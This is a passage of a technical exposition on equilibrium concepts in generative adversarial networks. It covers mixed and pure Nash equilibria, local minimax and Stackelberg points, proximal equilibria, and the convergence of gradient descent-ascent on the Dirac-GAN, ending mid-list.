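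Suppose the data are $N(0, 1/4)$ and $|w| \ge 1$. The best generator is again $w = 1$, $u = 0$, but the optimal discriminator is now $-|x|$, which is highest at zero. Against this fixed discriminator, the payoff is $\mathbb{E}|wZ + u| - \mathbb{E}|X|$. It is about 0.40 at $w = 1$, $u = 0$, and rises if the generator shifts or widens its output, for example to about 2.60 at $w = 1$, $u = 3$. Neither player can gain by changing alone, although the generator has not matched the data and the discriminator can still partly tell real items from artificial ones.

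A weaker discriminator can also restore an equilibrium. In the example with data from $N(0, 4)$, suppose the discriminator can only be a straight line, $D(x) = bx$ with $|b| \le 1$. The payoff is then $-bu$, and $b = 0$, $u = 0$ is a Nash equilibrium for any $w$, because the discriminator can compare the means of the two distributions but not their spreads. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) makes a similar point about GANs that are not realisable: whether an equilibrium generator exists depends on which features the discriminator computes, and there may be none if those features capture many higher-order moments.

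*On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (Zhang, 2022) shows that a generator able to produce the true distribution may not be enough for an equilibrium either, if training uses finite samples. The game compares $n$ real items with outputs that the generator makes by filtering $n$ fixed samples of noise. One setting of the filter would give the true distribution. The discriminator picks a direction and measures how much the real and generated items differ in average squared size along it.

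With finite samples, the generator almost surely cannot match the real sample in every direction at once. The discriminator's best response is the direction with the largest mismatch. But the generator can remove the mismatch in any one direction, which brings the payoff against that fixed discriminator to zero. A mismatch remains in another direction, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. Zhang also finds that a discriminator designed to respect the symmetry of the data can give a unique equilibrium, whose generator approaches the true one as the sample grows. Whether an equilibrium exists therefore depends on more than whether the generator is powerful enough.

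### Mixed strategies

These failures concern pure strategies. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium either, but it has a mixed one, and the same may be true of GANs. Nash's existence theorem doesn't apply directly, because it requires finite strategy sets and a network's weights vary continuously. Barnett notes that a theorem by Glicksberg covers many such games. It guarantees a mixed equilibrium if each player's weights range over a compact set and the payoff is continuous. One way to prove this is to approximate the game by finer and finer finite games, apply Nash's theorem to each, and take the limit of their equilibria.

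An example from Arora and colleagues meets these conditions. The data consist of three equally likely points, evenly spaced around a circle. The generator can only produce a single point, at an angle $\theta$. The discriminator chooses an angle $\phi$, where its score is 1, and the score falls quickly on both sides. Whatever $\theta$ is, the discriminator can choose a data point far from it and get a payoff of about 1/3. But the generator can then move to that point and lower the payoff to about −2/3, so there is no pure equilibrium.

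Now suppose the generator picks one of the three data points at random, and the discriminator picks an angle on the circle uniformly at random. The generator's average output matches the data, so every discriminator gets zero. Every point on the circle has the same average score, so every generator gets zero too, which makes this pair of strategies a mixed equilibrium.

The one-dimensional Wasserstein example, in which $u$ is unbounded, also has a mixed equilibrium. The generator keeps $w = 1$ but draws $u$ from $N(0, 3)$. The variances add, so the overall output has the same distribution as the data, $N(0, 4)$. This strategy and a constant discriminator form an equilibrium, with a payoff of 0 rather than 0.80.

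Mixing helps here because it adds the spread the generator lacked. It would not help in the reversed example, where the data have variance 1/4 and the generator's output has variance at least 1, because mixing such generators can only increase the variance. That example's pure equilibrium is still an equilibrium when mixing is allowed, and since all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same payoff, the payoff stays at 0.40. A mixed equilibrium therefore need not match the data.

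### How large a mixture?

Arora and colleagues begin with an infinite mixture of generators. They assume that a generator can put nearly all of its output as close as desired to any chosen item. A mixture can then imitate any data distribution by drawing a real item at random and using a generator that produces something very close to it, and the discriminator can do no better than output one half. The linear generator with $|w| \le 1$ meets this assumption by setting $w = 0$, so a game can lack a pure equilibrium even though its mixtures can match the data.

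An infinite mixture is not practical, so they prove that a finite one is nearly as good. If $p$ is the number of weights in a network, a mixture of

$$T = \frac{C \Delta^2\, p \log(L L' L_\phi\, p / \varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

generators, all equally likely, forms an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium with a discriminator that always outputs one half. This means that neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. Here $C$ is a constant and $\Delta$ bounds the size of the function $\phi$ that replaces the logarithm in the payoff. The three $L$ terms limit how quickly the networks change with their weights, the discriminator with its input, and $\phi$ with its own.

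The proof draws $T$ generators at random from the infinite mixture. Their average payoff against any given discriminator is probably close to that of the whole mixture. This has to hold for all discriminators at once, but discriminators with similar weights give similar payoffs, so checking a finite grid of them is enough. The number of discriminators in the grid grows exponentially with $p$, so $T$ needs to grow roughly in proportion to $p$.

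For networks with a million weights and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million generators, before including the constant and the logarithm. The full number is enough for the proof, but a much smaller mixture might work in practice.

Arora and colleagues also show that one larger network can imitate the mixture. It contains all $T$ generators and takes an extra noise input, whose range it divides into $T$ equally likely intervals, one for each generator. The interval containing the noise determines which generator produces the output. The network switches off the others by adding a large negative number just before their final layer, which turns negative values into zero. With this larger generator, the game has an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies. The network needs roughly $p^2/\varepsilon^2$ weights, again ignoring constants and logarithms, and one more layer than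 the original generators. The proof relies on the switching mechanism, which standard image generators lack, so Arora and colleagues leave open whether games with those generators have pure equilibria.

Even if such an equilibrium exists, its generator may have learned little. Arora and colleagues prove that a discriminator with $p$ weights cannot reliably distinguish the true distribution from a random sample of about $p/\varepsilon^2$ items, up to logarithmic factors. The discriminator could therefore gain almost nothing against a generator that produced only those items. Giving the discriminator more real data would not help, because the limit comes from its size. The finite mixture in their proof could also produce only a limited set of items, with each of the $T$ generators producing practically a single one.

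MIX+GAN is a small version of the idea, with at most five generators and five discriminators. The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and the Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety. Real images score 11.24. A mixture of five standard GANs scored 7.72, compared with 7.16 for a single GAN and 7.34 for a single GAN with about five times as many weights. This suggests that the extra weights don't account for all of the gain from mixing. But the theorem requires far more than five networks, and a better score does not show that the networks were near an equilibrium.

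### Finite games and limited searches

Oliehoek and colleagues avoid the problem of continuous weights by noting that computers store numbers with finite precision. A network therefore has finitely many possible settings, so Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium.

In mixed strategies, every local equilibrium of this finite game is also a Nash equilibrium. If a player could gain by switching to a very different network, it could also gain by slightly raising that network's probability, which is only a small change to its mixture. A player that gradually changes the weights of a single network can get stuck, because it may have to pass through worse settings to reach better ones.

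A better network can be hard to find because a million 32-bit weights allow up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ settings. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore define a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium as a pair of mixtures for which neither player finds an improvement when it runs its limited search once. If each player's search always comes within $\varepsilon$ of a best response, this is also an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium. Without that condition, a resource-bounded equilibrium may mean very little, since a search that never found any improvement would make every pair of strategies qualify.

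Oliehoek and colleagues' algorithm keeps a growing collection of generators and discriminators. At each step it uses linear programming, a routine method, to calculate the mixed equilibrium of the small game between the collected networks. It then trains a new generator and a new discriminator against these mixtures. If the new networks do better, it adds them to the collection and repeats; otherwise it stops. On artificial data with 9 or 16 clusters, the resulting mixtures covered every cluster, while ordinary GANs missed some. Newly trained opponents could gain very little against the mixtures but could easily exploit an ordinary GAN. The researchers chose these simple data so that they could see the whole distribution, and did not test the method on images.

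### Searching over distributions of weights

Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2018), in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*, keep the weights continuous and search for the best probability distributions over them. A Wasserstein GAN's payoff is linear in each player's distribution over weights, even when it is a complicated function of the weights themselves, because the payoff of a mixture is an average over its networks. This gives the game a convex structure that it lacks when each player chooses a single network.

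They extend mirror descent from finite games. In each round, each player multiplies the probability of every weight setting by a factor that increases with how well that setting does against the opponent's current mixture, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With exact calculations, the players' average mixtures over $T$ rounds give a payoff within order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the equilibrium payoff. A more elaborate version reduces this error to order $1/T$.

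These guarantees apply to any network architecture, but the algorithms have to update a probability for every possible setting of the weights, so Hsieh and colleagues call them "conceptual". Their practical version draws sample networks by gradient steps with added random noise, then replaces each batch of samples with its mean to save memory. They report results as good as or better than standard training methods. However, the convergence proof is about distributions over networks, and averaging the networks' weights is not the same as mixing the networks. In the Gaussian example, the equilibrium mixture draws $u$ from $N(0, 3)$, which has mean zero. Averaging the weights therefore gives the single generator $w = 1$, $u = 0$, which is not part of any pure equilibrium.

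Later work on finding mixed equilibria of continuous games includes *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (2022) and *Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games* (2022).

### One pair of networks or many?

Ordinary GAN training produces one generator and one discriminator, which is a pair of pure strategies. A mixed equilibrium can exist without this pair, or any other single pair, being an equilibrium. The Gaussian game has a mixed equilibrium, but for every pair of networks, at least one player can gain by switching to a different network.

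A generator drawn from an equilibrium mixture may also be a poor model of the data on its own. In the Gaussian game, each generator in the mixture produces a narrow distribution around its own $u$. Its distance from the data is $\mathbb{E}|Z - u|$, which averages 1.60 over the mixture. That is twice the distance of the best single generator, even though the mixture matches the data perfectly.

One could instead treat the networks from successive stages of training as the mixture. Oliehoek and colleagues describe Fictitious GAN, a method that trains each network against the opponent's past versions. The mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium if both players find exact best responses at every step. That condition is hard to meet, and the Fictitious GAN experiments kept only five past versions of each network. Ordinary training doesn't use this mixture. Each network trains against the opponent's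 current version, and developers usually keep a single generator at the end.

The other option is to do the mixing inside one generator, as in the large network of Arora and colleagues. In the Gaussian game, a generator with two independent noise inputs could output $z_1 + \sqrt{3}\,z_2$, which has variance 4. This pure strategy would match the data and form an equilibrium with a constant discriminator. But its weights stretch the noise by a factor of 2, which violates the limit that removed the equilibrium. Keeping that limit requires a different solution concept. Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a "proximal equilibrium", in which the discriminator can partly adjust after the generator moves.

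## What replaces the Nash equilibrium when players move in order and search locally?

At a Nash equilibrium, neither network can do better by switching to any other weights while its opponent stays fixed. But in GAN training, gradient steps only explore weights near the current ones, and the discriminator keeps responding as the generator changes. Several other solution concepts allow for one or both of these differences.

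### Local Nash equilibria

A local Nash equilibrium keeps the opponent fixed but considers only small changes. For a payoff $f(x, y)$ that one player minimises by choosing $x$ and the other maximises by choosing $y$, it is a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ for which

$$f(x^*, y) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le f(x, y^*)$$

whenever $x$ and $y$ are within some small distance $\delta$ of $x^*$ and $y^*$.

At any such point, unless it lies on the boundary of a strategy set, both players' gradients are zero (the first-order condition), and $f$ does not curve downwards in any direction of $x$ or upwards in any direction of $y$ (the second-order condition). The second-order condition can be written as $\nabla^2_{xx} f \succeq 0$ and $\nabla^2_{yy} f \preceq 0$, which means that the first matrix of second derivatives has no negative eigenvalues and the second has no positive ones. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient.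 If the gradients are zero and both inequalities are strict, the point is a strict local Nash equilibrium.

Even a smooth game may have no local Nash equilibrium. An example is $f(x, y) = \sin(x + y)$, with $x$ minimising and $y$ maximising, which has no pure Nash equilibrium either. Both players' gradients equal $\cos(x + y)$, so they are zero only where $f$ is 1 or −1. The second derivative is $-\sin(x + y)$ for both players. Where $f$ is 1, it curves downwards in $x$, so the minimising player can gain by a small move in either direction. Where $f$ is −1, it curves upwards in $y$, so the maximising player can gain in the same way.

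### Are GANs sequential games?

Jin and colleagues argue that local Nash equilibria are the wrong target for GANs, even when they exist. In the standard formulation, $\min_G \max_D V$, we first pick a generator and then pick the discriminator that best tells its output from real data. Nash equilibrium is a concept for games in which players choose simultaneously. With neural networks the order can matter, and then a Nash equilibrium may not solve this min-max problem.

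This is a good argument about what GAN developers want. They usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator, so a generator that does well against only one discriminator is of little use to them. The argument is less convincing as a description of training, because gradient descent-ascent doesn't make the generator account for the discriminator's reply. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* suggested that the method often behaves as if the discriminator had moved first. The argument also applies only when each player chooses a single network. Jin and colleagues note that if the players can randomize over networks, the order stops mattering under the same conditions that guarantee a mixed equilibrium.

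### Local minimax points

The solution of the sequential game is a Stackelberg equilibrium, which Jin and colleagues also call a global minimax point. Finding one is NP-hard in general, so they define a local version. A pair $(x^*, y^*)$ is a local minimax point if there is a function $h$, with $h(\delta) \to 0$ as $\delta \to 0$, such that for every small enough $\delta$,

$$f(x^*, y) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le \max_{\|y' - y^*\| \le h(\delta)} f(x, y')$$

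whenever $x$ and $y$ are within $\delta$ of $x^*$ and $y^*$. The left-hand inequality is the same as before. On the right, the maximising player can now respond to the change in $x$, but only by moving a distance of at most $h(\delta)$. This may be further than the minimising player moved, as long as both distances shrink to zero together. Setting $h = 0$ gives back the local Nash condition, so every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point.

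Both gradients must again be zero at an interior point, but the second-order condition is different. With one parameter each, write $x$ and $y$ for small changes from the point. The change in payoff is then approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}ax^2 + cxy + \tfrac{1}{2}by^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the players' own second derivatives and $c$ is the mixed one. If $b < 0$, the maximising player's best response to $x$ is $y = -cx/b$. Substituting this in gives

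$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(a - \frac{c^2}{b}\right)x^2.$$

The leader therefore loses by moving if $a - c^2/b > 0$. For networks with many weights, let the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ collect the second derivatives that $a$, $b$ and $c$ stood for, so that $B$ is $\nabla^2_{yy} f$, and let $C^\top$ be $C$ with its rows and columns swapped. The corresponding sufficient condition is

$$B \prec 0 \quad \text{and} \quad A - C B^{-1} C^\top \succ 0.$$

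The matrix on the right is called a Schur complement. A stationary point that meets both conditions is a strict local minimax point. Because $b$ is negative, $-c^2/b$ is never negative, so a strong enough interaction between the players can make $a - c^2/b$ positive even when $a$ is negative.

Every point on the line $x + y = \pi/2$ is a local minimax point of $\sin(x + y)$. The Schur complement is zero there, so the test is inconclusive. But the payoff on the line is 1, and if the leader moves, the follower can return to the line and restore that payoff, so the leader gains nothing.

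### An example: one point, different learning speeds

Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference with

$$f(x, y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2.$$

At the origin both gradients are zero, and $a = -2$, $b = -2$ and $c = 5$. Since $a$ is negative, the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. If $y$ stays at 0, moving to $x = 0.1$ lowers the payoff from 0 to −0.01, which the minimising player prefers. But the follower's best response is $y = 2.5x = 0.25$, which raises the payoff to 0.0525. The Schur complement is $-2 + 25/2 = 10.5$, so the origin is a strict local minimax point.

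Whether gradient descent-ascent finds this point depends on how fast the players learn. Suppose that the maximising player learns $\gamma$ times as fast as the minimising player. For very small steps, the process follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{2x - 5y}{\gamma}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 5x - 2y.$$

The players approach the origin if the eigenvalues of this linear system have negative real parts, and rotate around it if the eigenvalues have nonzero imaginary parts.

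| Speed ratio $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the origin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1 \pm 6.40i$ | Spirals outwards |
| 1 | $\pm 4.58i$ | Circles in a closed loop |
| 2 | $-0.5 \pm 3.20i$ | Spirals inwards |
| 100 | $-0.11$ and $-1.87$ | Approaches without circling |

At equal speeds, the players follow closed ellipses, $5x^2 - 4xy + 5y^2 = \text{constant}$. Steps of finite size overshoot the curve, so the players gradually spiral away from the origin. With a step size of 0.1, the ellipse grows by 10% at every step. For any $\gamma$ above 1, the origin is attracting if the steps are small enough. For $\gamma = 2$, the step size must be below about 0.095.

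### A much faster discriminator

This is an instance of a theorem by Jin and colleagues about twice-differentiable payoffs and very small steps. Every strict local minimax point is stable under gradient descent-ascent once $\gamma$ is large enough. Conversely, a stationary point that is stable for arbitrarily large $\gamma$ is a strict local minimax point, unless $\nabla^2_{yy} f$ has a zero eigenvalue there.

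In the proof, the eigenvalues separate into two groups when $\gamma$ is large. One group approaches the eigenvalues of $\nabla^2_{yy} f$ and describes how the fast player settles into its local best response. The other approaches $-1/\gamma$ times the eigenvalues of the Schur complement and describes how the slow player moves while the fast player stays near its best response. In the example above, these values are $-2$ and $-10.5/\gamma$. The point attracts both players if the eigenvalues in the first group are negative and the Schur complement is positive definite, which are the conditions that define a strict local minimax point.

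No single value of $\gamma$ is large enough for all games. For $-x^2 + 2xy - \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$, the origin is a strict local minimax point, but training converges to it only if $\gamma > 2$. At lower values, training can also settle at points that are not local minimax. For $x^2 + 2xy + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$, the origin is stable whenever $\gamma < 2$, even though the maximising player is at a minimum of its own payoff. This origin is a local maximin point, which is the solution when the maximising player moves first. Jin and colleagues combine two games of these kinds, so that the generator in effect moves first in one pair of parameters and the discriminator in the other. The combined game can have a stable point that is not a local solution for either order of moves.

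The exception for degenerate points may be important for neural networks. Suppose a hidden unit in the discriminator outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into the unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. The discriminator's payoff is therefore flat in that direction, and $\nabla^2_{yy} f$ has a zero eigenvalue at a stationary point. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, find that gradient methods often fail to converge to degenerate local minimax points. They conclude that non-convex games need new algorithms or further solution concepts.

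### When the best response is far away

A global minimax point need not be a local minimax point, or even a stationary point. This differs from ordinary minimisation, where every global minimum is also a local minimum.

Jin and colleagues' example is $f(x, y) = 0.2xy - \cos y$, with $x$ between −1 and 1 and $y$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. If $x = 0$, the follower has two best responses, $y = \pi$ and $y = -\pi$, each with a payoff of 1. If $x$ moves to 0.1, the payoff is about 1.06 near $y = \pi$ and 0.94 near $y = -\pi$. A follower who can search everywhere would choose the higher payoff, and by symmetry could also get about 1.06 if $x$ moves to −0.1. The leader should therefore stay at 0, and $(0, -\pi)$ is a global minimax point.

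A follower who starts at $-\pi$ and searches only nearby cannot reach the other peak. The leader can then lower the payoff to 0.94 by moving to 0.1, so $(0, -\pi)$ is not a local minimax point. The gradient in $x$ there is $-0.2\pi$, about −0.63, so gradient training would not stop at that point. The same could happen in a GAN if the threat that keeps the generator in place came from a very different discriminator that small changes to the current one would not reach.

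Jin and colleagues show that local minimax points may also fail to exist, using the example $y^2 - 2xy$ with both variables between −1 and 1. They prove that a global minimax point is also a local one if, for every $x$, all the follower's local maxima are global and the payoff is strongly concave near them. A discriminator whose payoff is strongly concave in its weights would meet this condition, but one with hidden layers generally would not.

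### When the two losses are not opposed

A local minimax point is defined by a single shared payoff, so the concept doesn't cover GANs trained with the non-saturating loss. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give a definition that does. Let the leader minimise a loss $f_1(x, y)$ and the follower a loss $f_2(x, y)$. Near a suitable point, the equation $\nabla_y f_2(x, y) = 0$ defines the follower's response $y = r(x)$. With one parameter each, the leader's loss then changes at the rate

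$$\frac{d}{dx} f_1(x, r(x)) = \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial y}\, r'(x), \qquad r'(x) = -\frac{\partial^2 f_2 / \partial x\, \partial y}{\partial^2 f_2 / \partial y^2}.$$

At a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, this rate is zero and the second derivative of $f_1(x, r(x))$ is positive. Jin and colleagues point out that the definition tacitly requires the follower's curvature to be nondegenerate, since otherwise $r$ may not be well defined. In a zero-sum game that meets this requirement, a differential Stackelberg equilibrium is the same as a strict local minimax point.

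In a general-sum game, ordinary gradient training may be unable to stop at such an equilibrium. Let $f_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - y$ and $f_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - x)^2$. The follower's best response is $y = x$, so the leader minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - x$ and chooses $x = 1$, for a loss of −0.5. But if $y$ stays at 1, the leader can lower its loss by reducing $x$. Gradient steps that ignore the follower's response therefore lead to the Nash equilibrium at $(0, 0)$, where the leader's loss is 0. This conflict cannot arise in a zero-sum game, because $\partial f_1 / \partial y$ is zero whenever the follower is at a stationary point of its own loss.

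Fiez and colleagues propose that the leader follow the full rate of change instead of its ordinary gradient. They prove that, in a zero-sum game, the only stable points of this process are differential Stackelberg equilibria. They also show that ordinary gradient steps can find these equilibria in some cases. If each player has one parameter and both learn at the same speed, stability requires $c^2 - ab > 0$. When $b < 0$, dividing by $-b$ gives $a - c^2/b > 0$, so any stable point where the follower is at a strict local maximum is a strict local minimax point. This proof fails with more parameters, although they report that counterexamples were hard to find among randomly generated matrices.

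### Between Nash and Stackelberg

The proximal equilibrium of Farnia and Ozdaglar also lets the discriminator respond, but charges it for moving. They replace the GAN's payoff with

$$V^{\text{prox}}_\lambda(G, D) = \max_{\tilde D}\; V(G, \tilde D) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\tilde D - D\|^2.$$

A $\lambda$-proximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game. Equivalently, it is a pair $(G^*, D^*)$ that satisfies

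$$V(G^*, D) \le V(G^*, D^*) \le \max_{\tilde D}\; V(G, \tilde D) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\tilde D - D^*\|^2$$

for every $G$ and $D$. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, any response becomes too expensive and the condition turns into the Nash condition. At $\lambda = 0$ the response is free, and the condition describes a global minimax point. The sets of equilibria are nested: raising $\lambda$ can remove some of them but never adds any. In the game $-x^2 + 5xy - y^2$, for instance, if ordinary distance in $y$ sets the charge, the origin is a proximal equilibrium for every $\lambda$ up to 10.5 and for none above it.

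Unlike a local minimax point, a proximal equilibrium must hold against generator changes of any size, so its generator is always a global solution of the min-max problem.

Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that some Wasserstein GANs have proximal equilibria. They measure the distance between two discriminators by how much their gradients differ, on average, over the real data. The second-order Wasserstein GAN penalizes moving probability over a distance $d$ by $\tfrac{\eta}{2}d^2$. In this version, the generator closest to the data forms a proximal equilibrium with $\lambda = 1/\eta$ if the best discriminators against all possible generators form a convex set.

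The Gaussian game with no Nash equilibrium meets this condition. The data are $N(0, 4)$, and the generator outputs $wz + u$ with $|w| \le 1$. If $\eta = 1$, the best generator has $w = 1$ and $u = 0$, the best discriminator is $x^2/4$, and the payoff is 0.5.

| How the discriminator responds to a shift $u$ | Payoff | Payoff at $u = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $0.5 - u^2/2$ | 0 |
| With a charge of $\lambda = 1$ | at least $0.5 + u^2/6$ | at least 0.67 |
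| Freely | $0.5 + u^2/2$ | 1 |

The generator gains from shifting only if the discriminator cannot respond. Even a response that incurs a penalty is enough to keep the generator in place.

The theorem for ordinary Wasserstein GANs has stricter conditions. It requires a similar convexity condition and also that, for every generator, the most efficient way of turning the data into the generator's output moves every item by at least $\lambda/2$. In the Gaussian game, the best generator's output is half as spread out as the data, so an item at $x$ moves by $|x|/2$, which is close to zero for items near the centre. The theorem therefore doesn't cover that game for any positive $\lambda$. The convexity conditions are also hard to check for neural networks, and there is no general reason to expect them to hold.

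### Stable points that are not equilibria

One can also drop the players' incentives from the definition and ask only where training settles. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, study points where both players' gradients vanish and to which the joint training dynamics return after a small disturbance. Their example has a generator with two parameters and a discriminator with one:

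$$L_G = (\theta_2 - \varphi\theta_1 - 1)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \varphi\theta_2 - 1)^2, \qquad L_D = \varphi\,(5\theta_1 + 4\theta_2 - 9).$$

At $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 1$ and $\varphi = 0$, both gradients are zero. With $\varphi$ fixed at 0, the generator's loss is $(\theta_2 - 1)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 - 1)^2$, which has a saddle at this point. The generator can lower its loss by moving $\theta_1$ in either direction, so the point is not a local Nash equilibrium.

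Training still returns to this point. If $\theta_1$ rises slightly above 1, the slope of $L_D$ in $\varphi$ becomes positive, so the discriminator lowers $\varphi$ below zero, which rotates the saddle. Once $\varphi$ has fallen far enough, raising $\theta_1$ further would increase the generator's loss, so the generator turns back. The eigenvalues for small disturbances give decay rates of about 0.18 and 0.41, the second combined with rotation. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle, which would roll off if the saddle stood still but can stay near the centre if the saddle spins fast enough.

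The point is not a differential Stackelberg equilibrium either. $L_D$ is linear in $\varphi$, so the follower's loss has zero curvature and the follower has no well-defined best response. Stability here is a property of the training process and does not mean that either network is doing well on its own loss.

A local Nash equilibrium also doesn't have to be stable in a general-sum game. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + 2xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + 2xy$. The origin is a Nash equilibrium, since each player's best response to 0 is 0. But if $x$ is slightly positive and $y = -x$, each player's gradient step moves their variable further from 0.

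### Which concept implies which?

For zero-sum games, Zhang and colleagues cite the result that a pair is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is both a global minimax point and a global maximin point. Matching pennies has points of both kinds in pure strategies, but no pair is both. Zhang and colleagues also find that local minimax points and local Nash equilibria are the same if the payoff is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$. These points are then full Nash equilibria too, because a player who cannot gain by a small change cannot gain by a large one.

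The table covers zero-sum games with a twice-differentiable payoff. Its claims about stability also assume very small gradient steps. As before, $\gamma$ is how many times faster the maximising player learns.

| A pair that is a … | is also a … | if … |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | local Nash equilibrium | always |
| Nash equilibrium | $\lambda$-proximal equilibrium | always, for every $\lambda$ |
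| $\lambda$-proximal equilibrium | global minimax point | always |
| global minimax point | $\lambda$-proximal equilibrium | the game is a Wasserstein GAN that meets Farnia and Ozdaglar's conditions |
| global minimax point | local minimax point | all the follower's local maxima are global, and the payoff is strongly concave near them |
| local Nash equilibrium | local minimax point | always |
| local minimax point | Nash equilibrium | the payoff is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$ |
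| strict local minimax point | differential Stackelberg equilibrium | always; the converse needs $\nabla^2_{yy} f \prec 0$ |
| strict local Nash equilibrium | stable stationary point | always, for every $\gamma$ |
| strict local minimax point | stable stationary point | $\gamma$ is large enough for that game |
| stationary point that is stable for arbitrarily large $\gamma$ | strict local minimax point | $\nabla^2_{yy} f$ is not degenerate |

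## Does gradient training converge to an equilibrium?

Even when a GAN has a Nash equilibrium, gradient descent-ascent may circle it forever. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) shows this with a GAN that has only two weights.

### The smallest GAN

In their "Dirac-GAN", every real item is the number 0. The generator ignores its noise and always outputs its single weight, $\theta$. The discriminator gives an item $x$ the score $\psi x$, where $\psi$ is its only weight, and a higher score means that the item is more likely to be artificial. The payoff is

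$$L(\theta, \psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0), \qquad f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t}),$$

which the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises. The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere.

If both players take gradient steps of size $h$ at the same time, the update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - h f'(\theta_k\psi_k)\,\psi_k, \qquad \psi_{k+1} = \psi_k + h f'(\theta_k\psi_k)\,\theta_k.$$

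Near the equilibrium, $f'$ is about $f'(0) = 1/2$, so each step multiplies the pair $(\theta, \psi)$ by the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -h/2 \\ h/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When both players update simultaneously, the Jacobian of the update at the equilibrium has eigenvalues $1 \pm (h/2)i$, where $h$ is the step size. Their absolute value, $\sqrt{1 + h^2/4}$, is above 1 for every step size, so training spirals outwards. With $h = 0.1$, one circuit takes about 126 steps, and the distance from the equilibrium doubles in about 555 steps. In the limit of very small steps, the eigenvalues of the dynamics are $\pm i/2$, which have no real part, so $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant. If the players take turns instead, Mescheder and colleagues find that training settles into stable cycles.

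The circling happens because the generator overshoots the data. If $\theta$ starts above 0, the discriminator learns a positive slope, which pushes the generator towards the data. The slope is steepest just as the generator arrives, so the generator keeps going, and the same thing happens on the other side. Starting the generator at 0 doesn't help unless $\psi$ is also 0. Every slope gives the discriminator the same payoff there, but with a nonzero slope the generator can improve its own payoff by moving away.

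The non-saturating loss helps only a little. Mescheder and colleagues find that it makes the continuous dynamics converge, but extremely slowly. Starting 0.1 from the equilibrium, they take roughly 190 circuits to halve that distance. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the outward drift from overshooting cancels the inward pull at a distance of about 0.45, so training keeps circling there.

### Adding damping

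A gradient penalty fixes the problem by making the discriminator pay for having a slope. In general, the penalty is $\gamma/2$ times the average squared gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to its input. For the Dirac-GAN it is $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, which the discriminator subtracts from its payoff. The equilibrium stays where it was, because the slope there is already zero. For very small steps, the dynamics near it become

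$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix} \theta \\ \psi \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1/2 \\ 1/2 & -\gamma \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \theta \\ \psi \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac{1}{4}}.$$

Both eigenvalues now have negative real parts for any $\gamma > 0$, so training converges if it starts near the equilibrium and its steps are small enough. At $\gamma = 0.2$ the eigenvalues are $-0.1 \pm 0.49i$ and the players spiral inwards. At $\gamma = 1$ both are $-0.5$ and the rotation disappears. A stronger penalty slows convergence again. At $\gamma = 4$ the eigenvalues are $-0.06$ and $-3.94$, and the one closer to zero limits how fast training converges.

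Adding Gaussian noise to both the real and the generated items also works. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, the eigenvalues are

$$\lambda = -\frac{s^2}{4} \pm \sqrt{\frac{s^4}{16} - \frac{1}{4}}.$$

Switching to a Wasserstein GAN does not make training converge if the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step. The discriminator's best slope jumps from −1 to 1 when $\theta$ changes sign, and gradient steps cannot follow the jump. WGAN-GP, a popular variant, penalises the discriminator when the size of its gradient differs from 1. It also fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN, because the discriminator's slope must be 0 at the equilibrium.

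### Convergence from nearby

The Dirac-GAN is an extreme case because all of its data sit at one point. For data with more spread, *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, by Nagarajan and Kolter, proves that small gradient steps do converge if they start close enough to a suitable equilibrium. The main version of the theorem has four assumptions:

- The GAN is realisable. At the equilibrium, the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator's score is 0 on all the data, which means a probability of one half.
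- The function $f$ in the payoff has a nonzero slope and curves downwards at 0. This is true of the original GAN but not of a Wasserstein GAN, where $f(t) = t$.
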